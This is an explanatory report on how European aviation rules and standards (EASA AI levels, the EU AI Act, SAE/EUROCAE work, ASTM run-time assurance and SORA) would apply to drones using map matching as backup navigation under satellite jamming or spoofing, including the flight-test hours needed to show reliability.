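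The proposal may not cover the most important case here, a drone that navigates alone after losing satellite signals. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, classifies AI as Level 1 if it assists people, Level 2 if it acts under their oversight, and Level 3 if it operates with little or no human intervention. Such a drone appears to fall under Level 3. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* and other accounts describe the proposal as a general framework. 120magl, a blog on European drone rules, reports in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* that the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

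The same drone might fall under Level 2 if a remote pilot supervises the flight, but a pilot who sees only the reported position on a map cannot tell when it is wrong. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA's guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June, the agency released a draft concept paper that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft is meant to guide developers and is not yet a requirement.

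The evidence EASA expects would still suit a map matcher well. EASA asks applicants, among other things, whether validation covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and what the system should not be used for. Because a backup matcher normally operates after satellite loss, which is an abnormal condition for the aircraft, developers would need to test it mainly in that state, with the position estimate, search area and clock it would have after interference.

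According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI used as a safety component in products under EU sector laws begin on 2 August 2028. This general date does not by itself establish when drones will have to comply, because the Act applies to aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation.

Existing standards for aircraft software assume that engineers can trace each line of code to a written requirement, which is not possible for the weights of a neural network. A joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is meant to close this gap. Slides by the two organisations (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, now gives 31 December. A further delay would not be surprising. Reports covering use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so developers of learned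 flight policies will have to wait longer for specific guidance.

Under a development standard of this kind, a component's importance normally comes from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The matcher may need less supporting evidence if it is assessed as a rarely used backup than if it is assessed as the main source. In a region where aircraft meet interference every day, "main source" is the accurate description.

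ASTM's run-time assurance practice is the only one of the four written directly for functions without conventional assurance. It also applies to off-the-shelf functions, and in both cases it places the assurance requirements on the surrounding components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, described the revision that led to the current edition. The earlier edition covered only unmanned aircraft, while the current title covers aircraft systems in general.

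The practice provides a structure, but it does not supply an independent position when a drone loses satellite navigation. A developer still has to find a monitor and a backup that work without it, and show that they do.

Under the European version of SORA, the operator determines a risk level from I to VI and meets 17 safety objectives, with stronger evidence at higher levels. The target is less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. One objective treats satellite navigation as an external service. At levels I and II, the operator declares that the service is good enough. At level III, the operator needs evidence that it will stay good enough for the whole operation, and a means of monitoring it and reacting if it deteriorates. From level IV upwards, the operator must demonstrate the service's performance, and the authority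 checks the result.

This helps address jamming, because an operator near the Russian border could hardly show that satellite positioning will last for the whole flight. But the objective covers only services whose loss would lead directly to a loss of control. If a drone can continue on map matching, losing satellite positioning no longer has that effect, and the operator may have less to prove about it. The matcher must then be shown to be reliable as part of the aircraft's design. With or without map matching, the objective's wording fits spoofing poorly, because a false signal is not a loss of service.

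EASA also excludes security from SORA's scope, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. SORA therefore largely does not cover deliberate spoofing, even where aircraft encounter it daily.

For operations up to level IV, flight tests can supply some of the evidence, and the document gives 3,000 flight hours as proportionate to level III. If satellites were unavailable for 1% of that time, the matcher would have been the main source for only 30 hours. Even if it never failed in those 30 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be one every ten hours. The flights have to cover all the conditions in which the operator intends to fly, so an operator who plans to fly through interference should do much of the testing with satellite positioning switched off. Lowering the limit to one failure per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 failure-free hours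 with it off.
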